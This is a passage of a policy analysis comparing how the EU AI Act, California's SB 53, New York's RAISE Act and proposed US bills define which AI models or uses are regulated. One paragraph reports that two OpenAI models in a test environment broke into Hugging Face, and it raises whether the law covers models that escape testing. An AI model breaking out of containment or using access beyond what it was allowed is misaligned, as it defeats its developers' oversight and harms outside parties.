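| What the modifier knows about the original | Compute above which it becomes the provider |
|---|---:|
| Training compute | One third of that compute |
| Only that it is a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
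| Only that it is not a systemic-risk model | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The last two figures differ by a factor of 100. A company that uses 10²³ FLOP to modify a model counts as the provider of the modified model under one figure but not the other, so it needs to know which models are in the class.

### The list that the Commission must publish

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, and there is no sign of a public decision designating an individual model. Outsiders therefore cannot say with authority which models are in the class. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September the Commission would not say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the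 EU.

On 24 August the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, so officials must have a working list of their own.

For a model above the threshold, the general criterion creates the duties, so the list would only record them, and a model missing from it would not be exempt. The optional list under the American fentanyl law works the same way. If the Commission designates a model below the threshold, the designation itself creates the duties, and the public would learn of it only from the list.

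Membership also depends heavily on what companies report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and evaluation results. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) adds that providers still partly define what "frontier" means. That criticism applies more to the capability criterion than to the threshold, which is a number that an auditor could check against a company's records. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*).

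Another gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In July OpenAI confirmed that two models it was running in a test environment had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating such incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they raise doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

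The Commission's guidance treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product sold in the EU, and the duty to notify can begin during training. A model used only in a company's own tests is harder to fit within the definition. A research exemption makes more sense for a chemical in a locked laboratory than for a model that can act on the internet while its developer is still testing it.

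### Listing uses instead of models

Annex III of the Act instead lists uses of AI that legislators considered high-risk, grouped into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area contains specific uses, such as sorting job applicants or scoring people for credit, and an AI system counts as high-risk under the annex only if it matches one of them. Software that schedules police holidays, for example, is not covered even though it is used in law enforcement, because the annex does not list that use.

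The list covers only the uses it names, but it applies to any model, old or new, that somebody builds into a product for one of those uses. It therefore needs a new entry for a new harmful use but not for a new model.

Article 6(3) of the Act makes an exception for systems that match a listed use but play only a minor role in it. A system qualifies if it does not pose a significant risk of harm and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from past patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or prepares for an assessment that somebody else makes. Software that converts job applications into a single format would probably qualify, but software that ranks the applicants would not, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider, which has the most to gain from the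 exception, again makes the first decision about whether it applies and must keep a written assessment.

The Commission reviews the list every year. It can add a use within the eight areas if the use is at least as risky as those already listed, and can remove one that no longer poses a significant risk. The European Parliament and the member states' governments each have three months to object, extendable to six. Adding a ninth area requires new legislation. Officials therefore settle the details within limits set by legislators, which partly answers the objection that officials should not define the reach of a law.

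### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The AI omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, mostly postponed the rules on high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026. The rules for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, no AI system counts as high-risk until the classification rule applies, so the class currently has no members.

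The omnibus also added a ninth prohibited practice to the Act, covering AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives "nudification" apps as an example. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Commission can't add prohibitions by itself, so this one needed the full legislative procedure.

The omnibus seems to have left the procedure for systemic-risk models in Article 52 unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text from July 2026 labels passages that the omnibus added or amended, and Article 52 has no such labels.

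### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Every developer of such a model has some duties, but the heavier ones apply only if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

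The law has no capability criterion, no list of models and no power to designate one, so companies can work out which duties apply to them from two numbers. But as with the first American chip rule, a company must meet both conditions to be covered, so a well-funded laboratory with a very large model and nothing yet to sell would avoid the heavier duties. From 2027 a state department will recommend updates to the definitions each year, but they will take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

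Under SB 53, a model's training compute includes both the original training run and any later modification. Whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must count the original developer's compute is open to dispute. If it must, a modest fine-tune could make it a frontier developer. The EU's one-third guide, despite its faults, is clearer about how such a company is treated.

The New York legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million and, unusually, models distilled from one of them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The distillation clause was a class entry for one kind of derivative model, with a cost threshold to exclude hobbyists and small firms. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing to changes that brought it much closer to California's law,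 including the $500 million revenue test. New York requires faster incident reports than California, within 72 hours, and gives oversight to an office in its financial regulator.

| Law | General criterion | Named list | Who decides | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models, including any designated individually; no published list found | Provider notifies, Commission rules on objections and can designate | Rebuttal on notification; reassessment six months after designation |
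| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Intended use that poses a significant risk | Uses in eight areas | Provider first, subject to checks by regulators | Exception for minor roles; removal of the use from the annex |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million revenue | None | Developer, subject to enforcement by the attorney general | Change by the legislature |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Close to California's | None for models | Developer, subject to state oversight | Change by the legislature |

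California and New York can manage with so simple a test because their laws mostly require companies to publish and report.

### Bills before Congress

The main federal proposals would attach more serious consequences to membership in a regulated class, so they leave more decisions to officials. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a Commerce Department regulator to evaluate advanced models, with power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December.

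Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. In effect this produces a list of permitted models, one decision at a time. Every company would know where it stood before release, but only after waiting. If a review took 30 days and Google kept releasing a model every 12, then on average

30/12 = 2.5

of its models would be waiting for a decision. An approval that covered later versions from the same training run, as an EU notification does, would shorten the queue. It would also let through whatever the company changed in those versions.

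The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start after 18 months. The evaluators could look at a model during training, which would help with the gap the EU faces.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Its July version, H.R. 9925, set duties that varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That version aimed partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. Sorting developers by size is easy, but it reflects the hazard only as long as the largest developers produce the most dangerous models.

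The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes furthest. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. The list makes sense because nobody can safely wait for a superintelligent system to appear before testing for one, but it also makes the ban much broader than its title suggests. In November the American magazine *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalise AI systems that people already use.

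Whether that is right depends on how each trait is worded and how much of it a system must have. Commercial models already write software and work for hours without supervision, so an entry that named such an ability without setting a level would ban the sale of ordinary products. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would partly answer the complaint about breadth, but its boundary would still be hard to find, as METR's dispute with Anthropic over automated research showed.

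### What the combination gains and costs

Adding a designation power to a threshold helps most when the threshold works well for all but a few models. The threshold covers large training runs with little administrative effort, so officials can spend their time on the efficient or distilled models it misses. The power also weakens the incentive to train just below the threshold, because officials could still designate the resulting model.

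The seven criteria have no weights, which gives the Commission enough discretion to justify designating a great many models or almost none. A provider below the threshold therefore cannot predict whether its model will be designated. Such uncertainty would be intolerable in a criminal statute, but it is easier to accept here because a designation applies to one named company, which learns of its duties before anyone can fine it for ignoring them and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The provider also has a right to be heard and to submit evidence before any fine.

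The steps that make designation fair also make it slow. Officials have to notice the model, gather evidence and write a decision that will survive a challenge, while the developer prepares the next model. The delay is shorter when rules apply to a whole training run rather than to a product name. By the time officials issue a decision, an open-weight model may have thousands of copies and derivatives that the developer can't recall.

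So far the EU has had the drawbacks of this design but not all of its benefits. Companies below the threshold could have their models designated under criteria the Commission has not developed further, and there is no public sign that it has designated any such model. The easiest improvement would be to publish the names of the models already in the class. Modifiers would then know which compute limit applies to them, and outside researchers could point out models that seem to be missing. Most of these models are on public sale, so the Commission could name them while keeping their compute figures confidential.
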